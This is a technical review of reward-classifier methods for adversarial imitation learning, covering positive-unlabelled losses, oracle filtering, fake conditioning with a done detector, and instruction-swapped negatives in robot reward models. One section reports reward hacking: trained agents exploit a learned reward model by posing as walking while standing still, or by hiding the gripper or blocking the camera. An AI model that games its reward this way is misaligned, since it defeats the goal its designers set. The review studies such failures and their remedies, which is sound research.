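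Actor early stopping changes the data more directly. Żołna and colleagues compared three rules for ending an episode on lifting, stacking and putting a block in a box, using GAIL without constraining sets. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could work very well, but no single number suited all three tasks. Stopping according to the classifier's score reached human performance on all of them. Stopping according to the true reward was clearly the best, although the classifier was no more restricted than before. Unlike the true-reward rule, the score-based rule lets an episode continue after a success if the classifier has already begun to score successes low, so more successes enter the data as failures.

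## Treating the agent's data as unlabelled, from 2019

Early stopping keeps some of the agent's successes out of the classifier's training data. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, include these successes but don't label them as failures. They argue that people who use imitation learning usually care more about whether the agent completes the task than whether its behaviour matches the expert's, so the classifier should separate success from failure. The demonstrations are known successes. The agent's rollouts include both successes and failures, and since nobody has checked which are which, they should be left unlabelled.

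*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier from data of this kind, and researchers have worked on it since the late 1990s. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, give the example of predicting who will use a mobile app. The developer has a list of current users and a random sample of the public. Some people in the sample would use the app and others wouldn't, but the developer doesn't know which.

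*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) divides positive-unlabelled learning methods into two groups. Some pick out likely negatives from the unlabelled data and then train an ordinary classifier, which is roughly what AGILE's filter does. Others treat all the unlabelled data as negatives but give them less weight. Xu and Denil used a refinement of the weighting approach, with a correction set by a single number.

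### Taking the successes back out of the loss

That number is the *class prior*, η, the assumed share of successes in the agent's data. For any set of examples, let L₁ be the average of −log D, the loss for treating them as successes, and let L₀ be the average of −log(1 − D), the loss for treating them as failures.

If someone had labelled everything, the classifier's loss would be

η · L₁(successes) + (1 − η) · L₀(failures).

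The demonstrations can stand in for the successes, but there is no separate set of failures. However, the agent's data are a mixture of the two, so

L₀(agent) = η · L₀(successes) + (1 − η) · L₀(failures).

Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) · L₀(failures) = L₀(agent) − η · L₀(successes).

Put this into the first formula, use the demonstrations for the successes, and the loss becomes

η · L₁(expert) + L₀(agent) − η · L₀(expert).

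Every term can now be computed without labels for the agent's data. Suppose that 50 of 100 agent states are successes. The middle term penalises high scores on all 100. The last term subtracts half of the penalty that the demonstrations would get if they were treated as failures. On average, this equals the penalty that the 50 successes added, so only the penalty on the 50 real failures remains.

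The refund is exact only if η is the true share and the demonstrations look like the agent's successes. Both assumptions cause trouble later.

The formula in the conference version, which Xu and Denil published in 2020, agrees with this derivation and is the one to implement. The 2019 preprint appears to swap the expert's and the agent's data in the correction, attaching η to the wrong set.

### Why a flexible network drives the loss below zero

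The difference L₀(agent) − η · L₀(expert) estimates a loss on failures. The true loss can't be negative, but the estimate can be, because it comes from a limited set of examples that a neural network can memorise.

For example, suppose η is 0.5 and the network recognises every training demonstration, scoring the demonstrations 0.999 and everything from the agent 0.01. L₀(expert) is then 6.9 and L₀(agent) is 0.01, so the estimate is about −3.4. If the network raises the demonstrations' scores to 0.999999, the estimate falls to −6.9. The estimate has no lower limit, so the network can keep reducing it by memorising the demonstrations. Every success by the agent still scores 0.01, which is the failure that the correction was meant to prevent.

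Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimate with

max{0, L₀(agent) − η · L₀(expert)},

so the network gains nothing by pushing it below zero. In training they apply the rule to each small batch. If the estimate is zero or more, the network takes a normal step. If it is negative, the network takes a step in the opposite direction, which raises the agent's scores and lowers the expert's. (The rule can allow a small negative margin, but Xu and Denil set it to zero in all their imitation experiments.)

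Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. They trained the positive-unlabelled classifiers on 100 even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones, and an ordinary classifier on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labelled. Without the lower limit, the positive-unlabelled classifier's training loss went negative, and its loss on new digits started below the ordinary classifier's but ended above it. With the limit, its loss on new digits ended the lowest of the three. The result is clear, but it comes from a fixed set of digits, about half of them even, whereas an agent's data change constantly.

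### A fixed prior while the agent improves

Suppose again that successes make up a share f of the agent's data and look just like the expert's. If f is at least η, the correction cancels a share η of them and leaves f − η among the negatives. The positives have weight η, so the best score for a success is

D = η / (η + f − η) = η / f.

With f = 0.6 and η = 0.5, a success scores 0.83, compared with 0.63 under GAIL's best classifier. With f = 1, it scores 0.5 under both methods.

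If f is below η, the correction allows for more successes than the agent has produced. The lower limit keeps the loss finite, but the classifier can then minimise it only by treating some failures as successes. The loss determines roughly how much of the agent's data the classifier accepts, but, as Xu and Denil point out, which examples it accepts depends on the network's tendencies. Near misses seem most likely to be accepted, in which case a prior that is too high early in training would produce something like AGILE's early false positives.

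The table gives the best score for a success at the three values of η that Xu and Denil chose for their three tasks.

| Successes in the agent's data (f) | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.7 | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | too lenient | too lenient | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | too lenient | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.83 | too lenient | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

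So a fixed η delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With η = 0.25, a success even scores lower than under GAIL once successes exceed a third of the agent's data (in general, once f exceeds η / (1 − η)). A high η helps late in training but makes the classifier too lenient for most of the early stage.

If η always equalled f, the best score for a success would be 1 throughout, even for a perfect agent. Xu and Denil acknowledge that η should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed and left a planned schedule or a running estimate to future work. AGILE has the same difficulty with ρ, which is in effect 1 − η.

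### Walker, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a two-legged walker has to move forward. In the other two, a robot arm faces a tray with three coloured blocks and a toy banana, and has to lift the banana or stack the red block on the blue one. They used 50 demonstrations for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking, all from policies trained on the true reward. In the arm tasks, the classifier received only small images from two cameras. The policy received positions and joint angles directly, so that difficulties with vision would affect the reward and not the control.

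They compared four systems, with five runs of each:

- the original GAIL
- GAIL with heavy image augmentation
- GAIL with the positive-unlabelled loss
- the same with the lower limit at zero

All four came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and its policy never learned. The full method came close to the expert, learned much faster than augmented GAIL and reached a higher peak. On stacking, augmented GAIL's classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The full method peaked far higher than augmented GAIL but never matched the expert.

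Every system except the original GAIL had the same augmentation, so the advantage over augmented GAIL must come from the new loss. This is good evidence that the loss helps when the classifier works from images. Xu and Denil wrote in the preprint that the change largely eliminates overfitting, but in the conference version they report that performance on both arm tasks levels off and eventually declines. They suspect that the lower limit, which works well on a fixed data set, is less effective when the data keep changing. The fixed prior may also contribute, because more and more successes stay among the negatives as f rises above η.

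The most informative experiment is in an appendix. During training on the lifting task, with η at 0.5, Xu and Denil repeatedly measured how often the classifier accepted states from four sources. Three of these were fixed: the training demonstrations, other demonstrations that the classifier had never seen, and a set of failures. The fourth was the agent's latest data. (A fixed test set of this kind is what the AGILE experiments lacked.)

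| Source of the states | GAIL's classifier | Positive-unlabelled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | accepted throughout | accepted throughout |
| Unseen demonstrations | accepted less and less | accepted throughout |
| Failures | rejected | rejected |

GAIL's classifier had come to reject the expert's successes in demonstrations it hadn't trained on. Those demonstrations came from the same expert as the training ones, so a classifier that had learned only general differences between expert and agent would have treated both sets alike. It must have been recognising the particular recordings it trained on, which supports the claim by Żołna and colleagues that the classifier learns quirks of individual demonstrations once the agent becomes good.

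As the policy improved, the positive-unlabelled classifier accepted more of the agent's data, until the accepted share roughly matched η. This match is weak evidence that η was right, although Xu and Denil present it as the correct outcome. When a share f of the data scores η / f and the rest scores 0, the average score is η for any f. The loss would therefore produce a similar match whether the agent succeeded 60% or 90% of the time.

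They also varied η on the lifting task. The classifier ended up rejecting everything, including the unseen demonstrations, when η was low, and accepting everything, including failures, when it was high. Of the values tested, 0.5 gave both the best classifier and the best policy. These results roughly match what the formula predicts, and they mean the method can fail completely if η is too low or too high.

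Orsini and colleagues included this loss in the comparison where spectral normalisation performed best. Their robots' states were lists of numbers instead of images, which leaves fewer irrelevant details to memorise, so the comparison is weak evidence about camera-based tasks.

### Protecting a reward model from exploitation

Xu and Denil used the same loss for a second problem, nearly the reverse of the first. Engineers can train a network to predict the reward of a new state, using recorded trajectories in which every state is labelled with a reward. The network may predict far too high a reward for states unlike those in the recordings, and reinforcement learning will lead the agent to those states.

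This happened in all three tasks. The walker posed as if it were walking but stood still. In lifting, the arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In stacking, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the blocks.

The remedy is a second network that decides whether the prediction can be trusted. The recorded states are its positives, since there the prediction can be checked against a known reward. The agent's states are unlabelled, because some resemble the recordings and others don't. If r(s) is the predicted reward for state s, the agent receives

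[D(s) > 0.5] · r(s),

which is the prediction if the state looks familiar and 0 otherwise. Here a high D means only that the state is familiar. The recordings came from every stage of an expert policy's training, so they included plenty of failures with correspondingly low rewards.

On lifting, only the full method did about as well as the true reward. On stacking, the positive-unlabelled gate reached the best possible performance, while a standard gate, trained with the agent's states as negatives, matched it at first and then deteriorated. Another common safeguard, which trains several reward models and uses the lowest prediction, helped the walker for a while, but then its performance collapsed too.

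On stacking, the gate worked better than the same loss did in imitation. The comparison isn't fair, however, because the gated system had learned from the true reward of every recorded state. Another drawback of a gate is that the agent gets no reward for finding a new way to succeed that looks nothing like the recordings.

### Learning from stored data

The changing success rate is not a problem if the agent's data are fixed. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) start from a fixed collection of robot recordings, a few of which are demonstrations and the rest of unknown quality. Their system, ORIL (Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning), trains a positive-unlabelled reward model on the collection, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded state, and then trains a policy without further practice.

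They tested it on four tasks with a simulated arm, using 8,000 recordings per task and between 161 and 298 demonstrations. For two of the tasks, the table gives the average number of steps, out of 400, in which the task was complete. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every demonstration state, 0 for all others | 58 | 208 |
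| Ordinary classifier with augmentation | 173 | 232 |
| The same, with TRAIL's constraint on early frames | 224 | 178 |
| The same, with the positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The positive-unlabelled loss improved on the ordinary classifier in both tasks, though only by 11% on the second. TRAIL's constraint did about equally well on the first task but worsened performance on the second. The positive-unlabelled method worked even though its prior, η, was probably too high. Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout but report that only about a quarter of the recordings were successful.

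Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, combine the weighting approach with something close to AGILE's filter:

1. Train a positive-unlabelled classifier on the demonstrations and the stored data, with η = 0.2.
2. Rank the stored trajectories by average score, and take the lowest 80% as safe negatives.
3. Train a second classifier on the demonstrations and those negatives. (If the expert and the agent have the same kind of body, this step uses the ordinary loss.)
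4. Copy the stored actions, giving far more weight to actions that lead towards high-scored states.

Yan and colleagues found that the results weren't sensitive to η. The formula suggests why. As long as no score reaches its ceiling, changing η multiplies all the best scores by the same factor, so the ranking in step 2 stays the same. A system that uses the scores only to rank examples should therefore tolerate a poor guess much better than one with a fixed cut-off at 0.5. Their guess was also a good one. In their standard data, expert steps made up about a sixth of the collection. (Their printed loss seems to have a maximum where the signs require a minimum, so this formula also needs checking before use.)

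Researchers have also used this division of the data for other purposes. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) infers the limits that an expert respects, such as areas to stay out of. It treats demonstrated states as permitted and the policy's own states as a mixture of permitted and forbidden. It also keeps the clearest forbidden examples from earlier rounds so that the classifier doesn't forget them. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) first selects reliable forbidden states by their distance from the demonstrations. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) uses a positive-unlabelled component to learn reusable skills from a little expert data and a lot of mixed data that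 is easier to collect.

### Choosing η without a test of success

In joint training, η is hard to set. Xu and Denil found that the best value differs between tasks, and they say it also depends on the number of demonstrations. They found these values by trial and error. Like tuning AGILE's ρ, this requires a measure of success that the classifier's intended users don't have.

η also isn't the same as the agent's success rate, because the classifier scores single states and its positive examples come from whole demonstrations, including the moments before the arm has touched anything. An agent that approaches the banana correctly but always drops it has a success rate of zero, yet many of its states look like the expert's. Counting the agent's successes by hand therefore wouldn't give the right η.

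Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the need for η depends on whether any classifier under consideration can recognise success perfectly. If one can, the classifier can be chosen without η by taking those that accept every demonstration and selecting the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled examples. The number of examples this rule needs grows with the flexibility of the classifiers under consideration. A network that can memorise the demonstrations would satisfy the rule by accepting nothing else, so the restrictions described in the previous section are still necessary.

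If no classifier is perfect, finding the best one requires η. Suppose all attempts look identical on camera, and either 90% or 10% of them succeed. The demonstrations and the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish them. Yet a classifier that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Mansouri and Ben-David show that without η, the error can be as large as the best classifier's error multiplied by the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, which is nine to one here. This ratio is smallest when successes and failures are equally common. It grows without limit as the agent's success rate approaches 100%, which is also when mislabelled successes are the biggest problem.

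### When the demonstrations don't represent success

The correction term in the loss also assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of all successes. This assumption fails if the agent succeeds in one particular way more often than the expert does. If a kind of success is k times as common among the agent's successes as among the expert's, the score that minimises the loss for that kind is η / (fk), provided that this is at most 1 and that no other kind is too rare among the agent's successes compared with the expert's.

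Suppose the expert succeeds in two ways, A and B, equally often. The agent succeeds 90% of the time, and two-thirds of its successes are of type A. Type A then makes up 60% of the agent's data. With η = 0.5, the scores are:

| Kind of success | GAIL | Positive-unlabelled, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, which the agent favours | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The correction makes type A's low score slightly lower. At η = 0.5, both methods score a kind of success below 1/2 as soon as it is more common in the agent's data than in the expert's. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore deals well with memorised demonstrations, as the lifting experiment showed, but not with an agent that succeeds in its own way. With a larger η, a kind of success can become more common in the agent's data before its score falls below 1/2, but the scoring is also more lenient early on.

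Positive-unlabelled training seems to tolerate some mismatch between the demonstrations and the agent's data in practice. Xu and Denil made the unused blocks cubes in the demonstrations and slightly longer bricks in the agent's training, a difference that a classifier can easily exploit even though people hardly notice it. The positive-unlabelled systems did better than the ordinary ones in both imitation and reward gating, and the gated system stayed close to the best possible performance. Because these blocks had nothing to do with the task, the result is only weak evidence about what happens when the agent succeeds in a different way from the demonstrations.

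Mansouri and Ben-David quantify the effect of unrepresentative demonstrations. If one kind of success is ten times rarer among the demonstrations than among successes in general, a learner may need about ten times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee, even if a perfect classifier exists. If the demonstrations omit that kind, there is no guarantee.

Demonstrations can also include failures. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, mixed good demonstrations with poor ones on three simulated walking tasks. They report that a positive-unlabelled GAIL performed about as well as plain GAIL, and sometimes worse. This isn't surprising, because the positive-unlabelled version still treats every demonstration as a success.

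Their own method instead treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the agent's data as the known class. Early in training the agent performs badly, so poor demonstrations resemble its behaviour and score low, while good ones differ from it and score high. The method did better than GAIL on the walking tasks and was the best of five on a nut-fitting task with ten human recordings, only three of which were good.

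The advantage is temporary by design, because as the agent improves, the good demonstrations begin to look like its own behaviour and their scores fall. Wang, Du and Xu observed this decline in their experiments and prove that, in the ideal case, training ends with an agent that imitates the whole mixture, including the poor demonstrations. They present this as a curriculum that starts with the best examples. Someone who wants only the good behaviour has a reason to stop training early, but again needs a measure of success to know when.

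Demonstrations for language models can be extremely narrow, because a question with many good answers often comes with only one. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a small "student" model using a larger "teacher" that they can query but not inspect. The teacher writes one answer per question, which counts as a known positive. The student then writes several answers, which count as unlabelled because some may be good even though they differ from the teacher's.

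There is no trained reward classifier and no η. The student rates each of its own answers with the teacher's answer in view, and rates the teacher's answer in the same way. If r is the student answer's rating minus the teacher's, the answer gets a weight proportional to

σ(γr) · e^(r/τ),

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants that control how sharply the weights favour the best answers. The weights for each question add up to 1, and training moves the student's probabilities for its answers towards them.

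A large language model judged the students' answers to geometry problems against those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, choosing the better of each pair by criteria such as correctness and helpfulness. This is a looser test than checking the result. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 61.3% after plain imitation to 72.4% with the method, and LLaMA3-8B's rose from 45.7% to 63.8%. When Kou and colleagues instead used the students' ratings as an ordinary reward, the win rates were 62.8% and 45.2%, so most of the gain came from how the method uses the ratings.

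Like Xu and Denil's method, this method does not label the learner's own answers as failures. It drops their statistical correction, so it does not require guessing a success rate. But because the weights for each question add up to 1, the learner is still trained to favour its highest-rated answer when all of its answers are wrong.

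## Measuring the damage and building safer negative examples, 2020

The filters, restrictions and corrected losses of 2018 and 2019 presuppose that mislabelled successes do serious harm. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna and colleagues tried to measure how much. They gave plain GAIL a kind of help that no real user would have, which they call *oracle filtering*:

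1. The agent attempts an instruction.
2. The simulator's own test of success judges the attempt.
3. A failed attempt joins the classifier's negatives. The system leaves a successful one out.
4. The classifier trains on the demonstrations and the remaining negatives, and its score determines the policy's reward as usual.

The filter is the only change to the training, and the policy never receives the true reward. Comparing success rates with and without the filter therefore gives an estimate of how much the wrong labels lower the success rate. The filter leaves no successes among the negatives, so the best classifier would give a success a score of 1 however good the agent became.

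### Three tasks and three sizes of demonstration set

The experiments used a platform that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BabyAI*. It offers 19 levels of grid-world tasks with instructions in a small artificial subset of English, a program that produces demonstrations, and another that checks success. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. Żołna and colleagues concentrated on three levels, each set in a single room with other objects lying around:

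- GoToLocal, as in "go to the yellow key", where a demonstration takes about 5 steps
- PickupLoc, as in "pick up a box in front of you", about 6 steps
- PutNextLocal, as in "put the green ball next to the red key", about 12 steps

The researchers counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded more than 99% of the time. Behavioural cloning needed 125,000 demonstrations to solve GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. They used these as the full demonstration sets and also tested an eighth and a sixty-fourth of each. Every configuration ran with three random seeds. A run ended after ten evaluations at 99%, or after 48 hours, so some of the unsolved cases might have been solved with more time.

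The table gives average success rates in percent. The last column shows results for the researchers' proposed remedy, fake conditioning with a "done detector", both explained below.

| Task and share of demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Oracle filtering | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal, all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
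| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| PickupLoc, all | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal, all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Plain GAIL solved none of these tasks and did worse than cloning in seven of the nine rows. Oracle filtering raised GAIL's success rate by 38 to 47 percentage points with the smallest sets, but by only 1 to 2.5 points with the full sets.

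Even when half of the negatives are successes, an ideal classifier would still score success well above failure, so GAIL's poor result must come from the trained classifier falling short of that ideal. The smallest set for GoToLocal has about 2,000 demonstrations, which are much easier to memorise than 125,000. Wrong labels and memorisation therefore seem to do the most damage in combination.

The paper says that agents trained with oracle filtering solved every level using an eighth of the demonstrations. Its table contradicts this, since they never exceeded 99% on PutNextLocal, even with all the demonstrations.

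Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) also published a two-page version, *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)*, with different figures for the same tests. In that version, GAIL reached 64.6% on GoToLocal with the smallest set, and oracle filtering reached 84.2% and 99.0% on PutNextLocal with the two smaller sets. The figures differ by as much as 17 points between versions, so they aren't precise. But with the smallest sets, the filter's advantage is about 35 points or more on every task in both versions, so the main finding holds whichever version is right.

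A fourth level, GoToRedBall, has only one instruction, which is to go to the red ball. With the smallest set, Żołna and colleagues report 78.5% for plain GAIL and 99.7% with oracle filtering, so the harm can occur even when the agent has only one instruction to follow. With the largest set, plain GAIL solved the level, at 99.4%.

### What the oracle supplies besides correct labels

Oracle filtering removes the wrong labels by identifying which of the agent's attempts succeeded, information that plain GAIL doesn't have. The classifier therefore compares known successes with confirmed failures, which is ordinary training for a success detector.

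That information is very useful. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on the true reward without demonstrations, and the agents solved GoToLocal in about a million episodes, PickupLoc in about 1.5 million and PutNextLocal in about 2.5 million. An oracle that judges every attempt is therefore enough, in principle, to solve all three tasks without an expert. Some of the 47 points on GoToLocal could come from this extra information rather than from removing a harm.

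The proposed remedy, which does not use the oracle, helps separate the two. It reached 98.9% on GoToLocal with the smallest set, against 99.5% for oracle filtering, and 96.5% against 98.2% on PickupLoc. Most of the gain therefore does not require knowing which attempts succeeded. The remedy also changes other things, so neither experiment perfectly isolates the effect of the labels, but it is unlikely that two such different ways of avoiding the same bad labels would both help this much for unrelated reasons.

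Better negatives can help more than oracle filtering does. On PutNextLocal with the smallest set, the remedy beat oracle filtering by more than 31 points. One likely reason is that, with oracle filtering, every positive still comes from the expert and every negative from the agent. The classifier can therefore still lower its loss by recognising the expert's quirks, and may then give a low score to a new success by the agent, which never appears in its training data. It presumably relies on those quirks more when success itself is hard to recognise, as when it has to remember which of two objects moved.

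### Giving a trajectory the wrong instruction

The remedy's main part is *fake conditioning*. It uses the fact that whether a trajectory succeeds depends on the instruction.

Suppose the instruction is "go to the yellow key" and the agent walks to the yellow key. GAIL stores this pair as a failure, which is wrong. Fake conditioning keeps the walk but replaces the instruction with another one drawn at random from the demonstrations, say "go to the grey box". Walking to the yellow key is a failure at going to the grey box, so the negative label is now right. If the agent had instead wandered into a corner, the new pair would be a failure as well. The system doesn't need to know whether the original attempt succeeded, because the label is wrong only if the trajectory happens to satisfy the new instruction. (The swap affects only the classifier's training data. The policy always acts on the real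 instruction.)

The technique has two variants, which get their negatives from different sources. *Agent fake conditioning* swaps the instructions on the agent's rollouts, while *expert fake conditioning* swaps them on the demonstrations and doesn't use the agent's data. The classifier in the expert variant could therefore finish training before the policy starts, so the two would no longer need to be trained together.

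Each variant has a weakness that the policy can exploit. The expert variant's classifier was trained only on competent, finished behaviour, so it may give high scores to clumsy failures unlike anything in its data. With all the PutNextLocal demonstrations, this variant's agents averaged 53.1%, compared with 94.9% for plain GAIL, and the researchers suspect that the policy was exploiting the classifier.

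The training data for the agent variant's classifier includes plenty of clumsy behaviour, but never paired with the instruction the agent was trying to follow. The classifier therefore learns to reject attempts at the wrong goal, but may not learn to reject half-finished attempts at the right one. For example, an agent that heads for the yellow key and stops two cells short looks much more like one obeying "go to the yellow key" than like one sent to the grey box.

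A second classifier, the *done detector*, covers this gap. It is trained with complete demonstrations and their real instructions as positives, and the same demonstrations cut short as negatives. For example, a five-step walk to the key is a positive, and its first three steps are a negative. These labels can't become wrong as the agent improves, because none of the examples come from the agent. The policy's reward is the average of −log(1 − D) over the two classifiers, so the agent has to go to the right place and finish the task to earn the highest reward.

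Every complete demonstration ends with a special "Done" action, and the classifier sees the actions. Unless the shortened demonstrations also end with "Done", the classifier could look for that action and ignore the task. The paper doesn't say how this was handled, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the work.

### What each part contributed

Żołna and colleagues also tried *blank conditioning*, which adds a classifier that separates the agent from the expert with the instruction hidden. They meant this to keep the agent's behaviour close to the demonstrations, where the expert variant's classifier is reliable. The table shows success rates with the smallest demonstration sets.

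| Source of the reward | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| Agent variant alone | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Agent variant, done detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Agent variant, blank conditioning | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Expert variant alone | 89.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| Expert variant, done detector | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| Expert variant, blank conditioning | 94.5 | 88.9 | 37.6 |

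Swapping instructions on the agent's rollouts accounts for most of the improvement, and the done detector adds another 7 to 9 points. The blank-conditioning classifier labels all the agent's successes as failures, as GAIL's does, and adding it to the agent variant lowered performance by 26 points on GoToLocal and 32 on PutNextLocal. The researchers had expected mislabelled successes to matter less in an auxiliary reward. The drop is further evidence that these errors harm training, and it was found without an oracle.

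Another experiment supports treating unfinished demonstrations as negatives. When the researchers trained plain GAIL on partial as well as complete trajectories, and treated the expert's partial ones as positives, its success rate with the full sets fell from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal.

The largest effect came from whether the agent could end an episode itself, which is unrelated to the classifier's labels. In all the experiments above, including GAIL's, the agent could do so by choosing the "Done" action. Without that option, every episode ran to the maximum number of steps. The table compares the two settings for the full remedy, with an eighth of the demonstrations.

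| Task | Agent can end the episode | Episode always runs to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 99.7 | 63.8 |
| PickupLoc | 99.2 | 47.3 |
| PutNextLocal | 99.6 | 15.9 |

The remedy without the "Done" action does worse than plain GAIL with it. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to shorter episodes, which give the agent more attempts for the same number of steps. The action probably also helps because demonstrations stop at the moment of success, so a rollout that continues past that point no longer resembles one. It is similar to actor early stopping, except that the policy decides when to stop instead of the classifier. Comparisons between labelling methods could easily mislead if the systems end their episodes differently.

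*BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the remedy's advantage over cloning by improving the platform's standard network and grid encoding. Over ten runs per setting, cloning now solved GoToLocal with 50,000 demonstrations and PutNextLocal with 100,000. The remedy had solved them with about 16,000 and 31,000, so it used roughly a third as many demonstrations as cloning, up from an eighth. With very few demonstrations, its advantage hardly changed. Given 5,000, the improved cloning reached 84.2% on GoToLocal and 12.5% on PutNextLocal, while the remedy had reached 98% or more on both with fewer. The remedy would presumably gain from the better network too, though unlike cloning, it needs a simulator to practise in.

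### Where the swap fails

Fake conditioning needs other instructions to swap in, and a robot that only ever stacks a red brick on a blue one has none. Żołna and colleagues suggest embedding the single task in a larger family of tasks. They trained an agent on GoToLocal and tested it on GoToRedBall, where it scored 98.9% with the smallest set of demonstrations, although only a fraction of them involved a red ball. This is a good solution if related demonstrations are as easy to collect as they are in BabyAI, but someone who has only recordings of one task would have to collect data for other tasks they don't need.

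Instructions can also overlap. In BabyAI's language, colour and location are optional, so an agent that picks up the red box in front of it has also obeyed "pick up a box" and "pick up the red box". The grammar allows 105 descriptions of a ball, box or key (three types, six colours or none, and four locations or none), and between four and six of them fit any given object. If all descriptions are equally common, 3–5% of the swapped pairs are actually successes, which does little damage. Even with a perfect agent, the best classifier would score a success at about 1/1.04, or 0.96, compared with 0.5 in plain GAIL. The error would be much larger for a household robot whose instructions include "tidy the kitchen", "clear the table" and "put the cups away".

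The opposite problem arises when the new instruction obviously doesn't fit the scene. If a room contains eight different objects out of BabyAI's 18 combinations of colour and type, then 10 of the other 17 "go to" instructions name something that isn't there. The classifier can reject those pairs from the first image alone. A classifier that learned only to do this would be useless, because the agent's real instructions always fit the room, so every attempt would score high. In BabyAI, the classifier has to use the agent's behaviour to reject the remaining seven instructions. In a collection that mixes kitchens with workshops, the first image would almost always be enough to reject a random swap.

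### Mismatched instructions since 2020

Later work on robots has used the same trick widely, mostly to train reward models on recordings, and often with harder negatives. In *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model learns to estimate how far a video has progressed towards its instruction, and to output zero if the two don't match. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be insufficient because the model would still train only on successful videos and might reward an agent's failures. They therefore also trained it on videos played forwards and then backwards. A robot that reaches for a cup and then moves in reverse looks like one that dropped it. Without the rewound videos, the rank correlation between the model's rewards and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

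*RoboReward* combines methods that closely resemble fake conditioning and the done detector. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might write the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", which the robot fails completely, or one about putting the pepper on a shelf, which it partly satisfies. The system also cuts successful videos short, and another model checks the resulting labels. The table shows the average error, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the smaller of RoboReward's two reward models.

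| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real attempts scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial negatives greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark, but most of the benchmark was made by the same process of rewriting and cutting, though people checked those labels. On real attempts, the artificial negatives made no difference, possibly because all three training sets already included real failures from the same type of robot. Still, the result suggests that a model can become good at recognising manufactured failures without getting better at recognising an agent's own.

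In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 10% of their training examples with an instruction from a different trajectory and labeled them "no match, no success". Their model separated matching from mismatched pairs by a margin of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the next best model. They didn't test the effect of removing only the swapped examples, so the contribution of the swap is unknown.

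Swapped instructions can also serve as a test. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* took an episode from its simulated playroom and changed the instruction to ask for a red robot that wasn't there, and its GAIL-style classifier then gave little reward. A low score alone doesn't prove much, though. In *ProgressCompass* (2026), a model called VLAC correctly reported zero progress on mismatched pairs, but with the right instruction it ended at −63.8, where a finished task should get 100. Because it scored matching pairs low too, its zeros weren't a sign that it had detected the mismatch.

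Visibly wrong instructions give a reward classifier a loophole, but they can be useful for training a policy directly. *Leap-VLA* (2026) pairs scenes with instructions that name an absent object and trains the robot to stay still, so the policy is meant to learn to recognize the mismatch.

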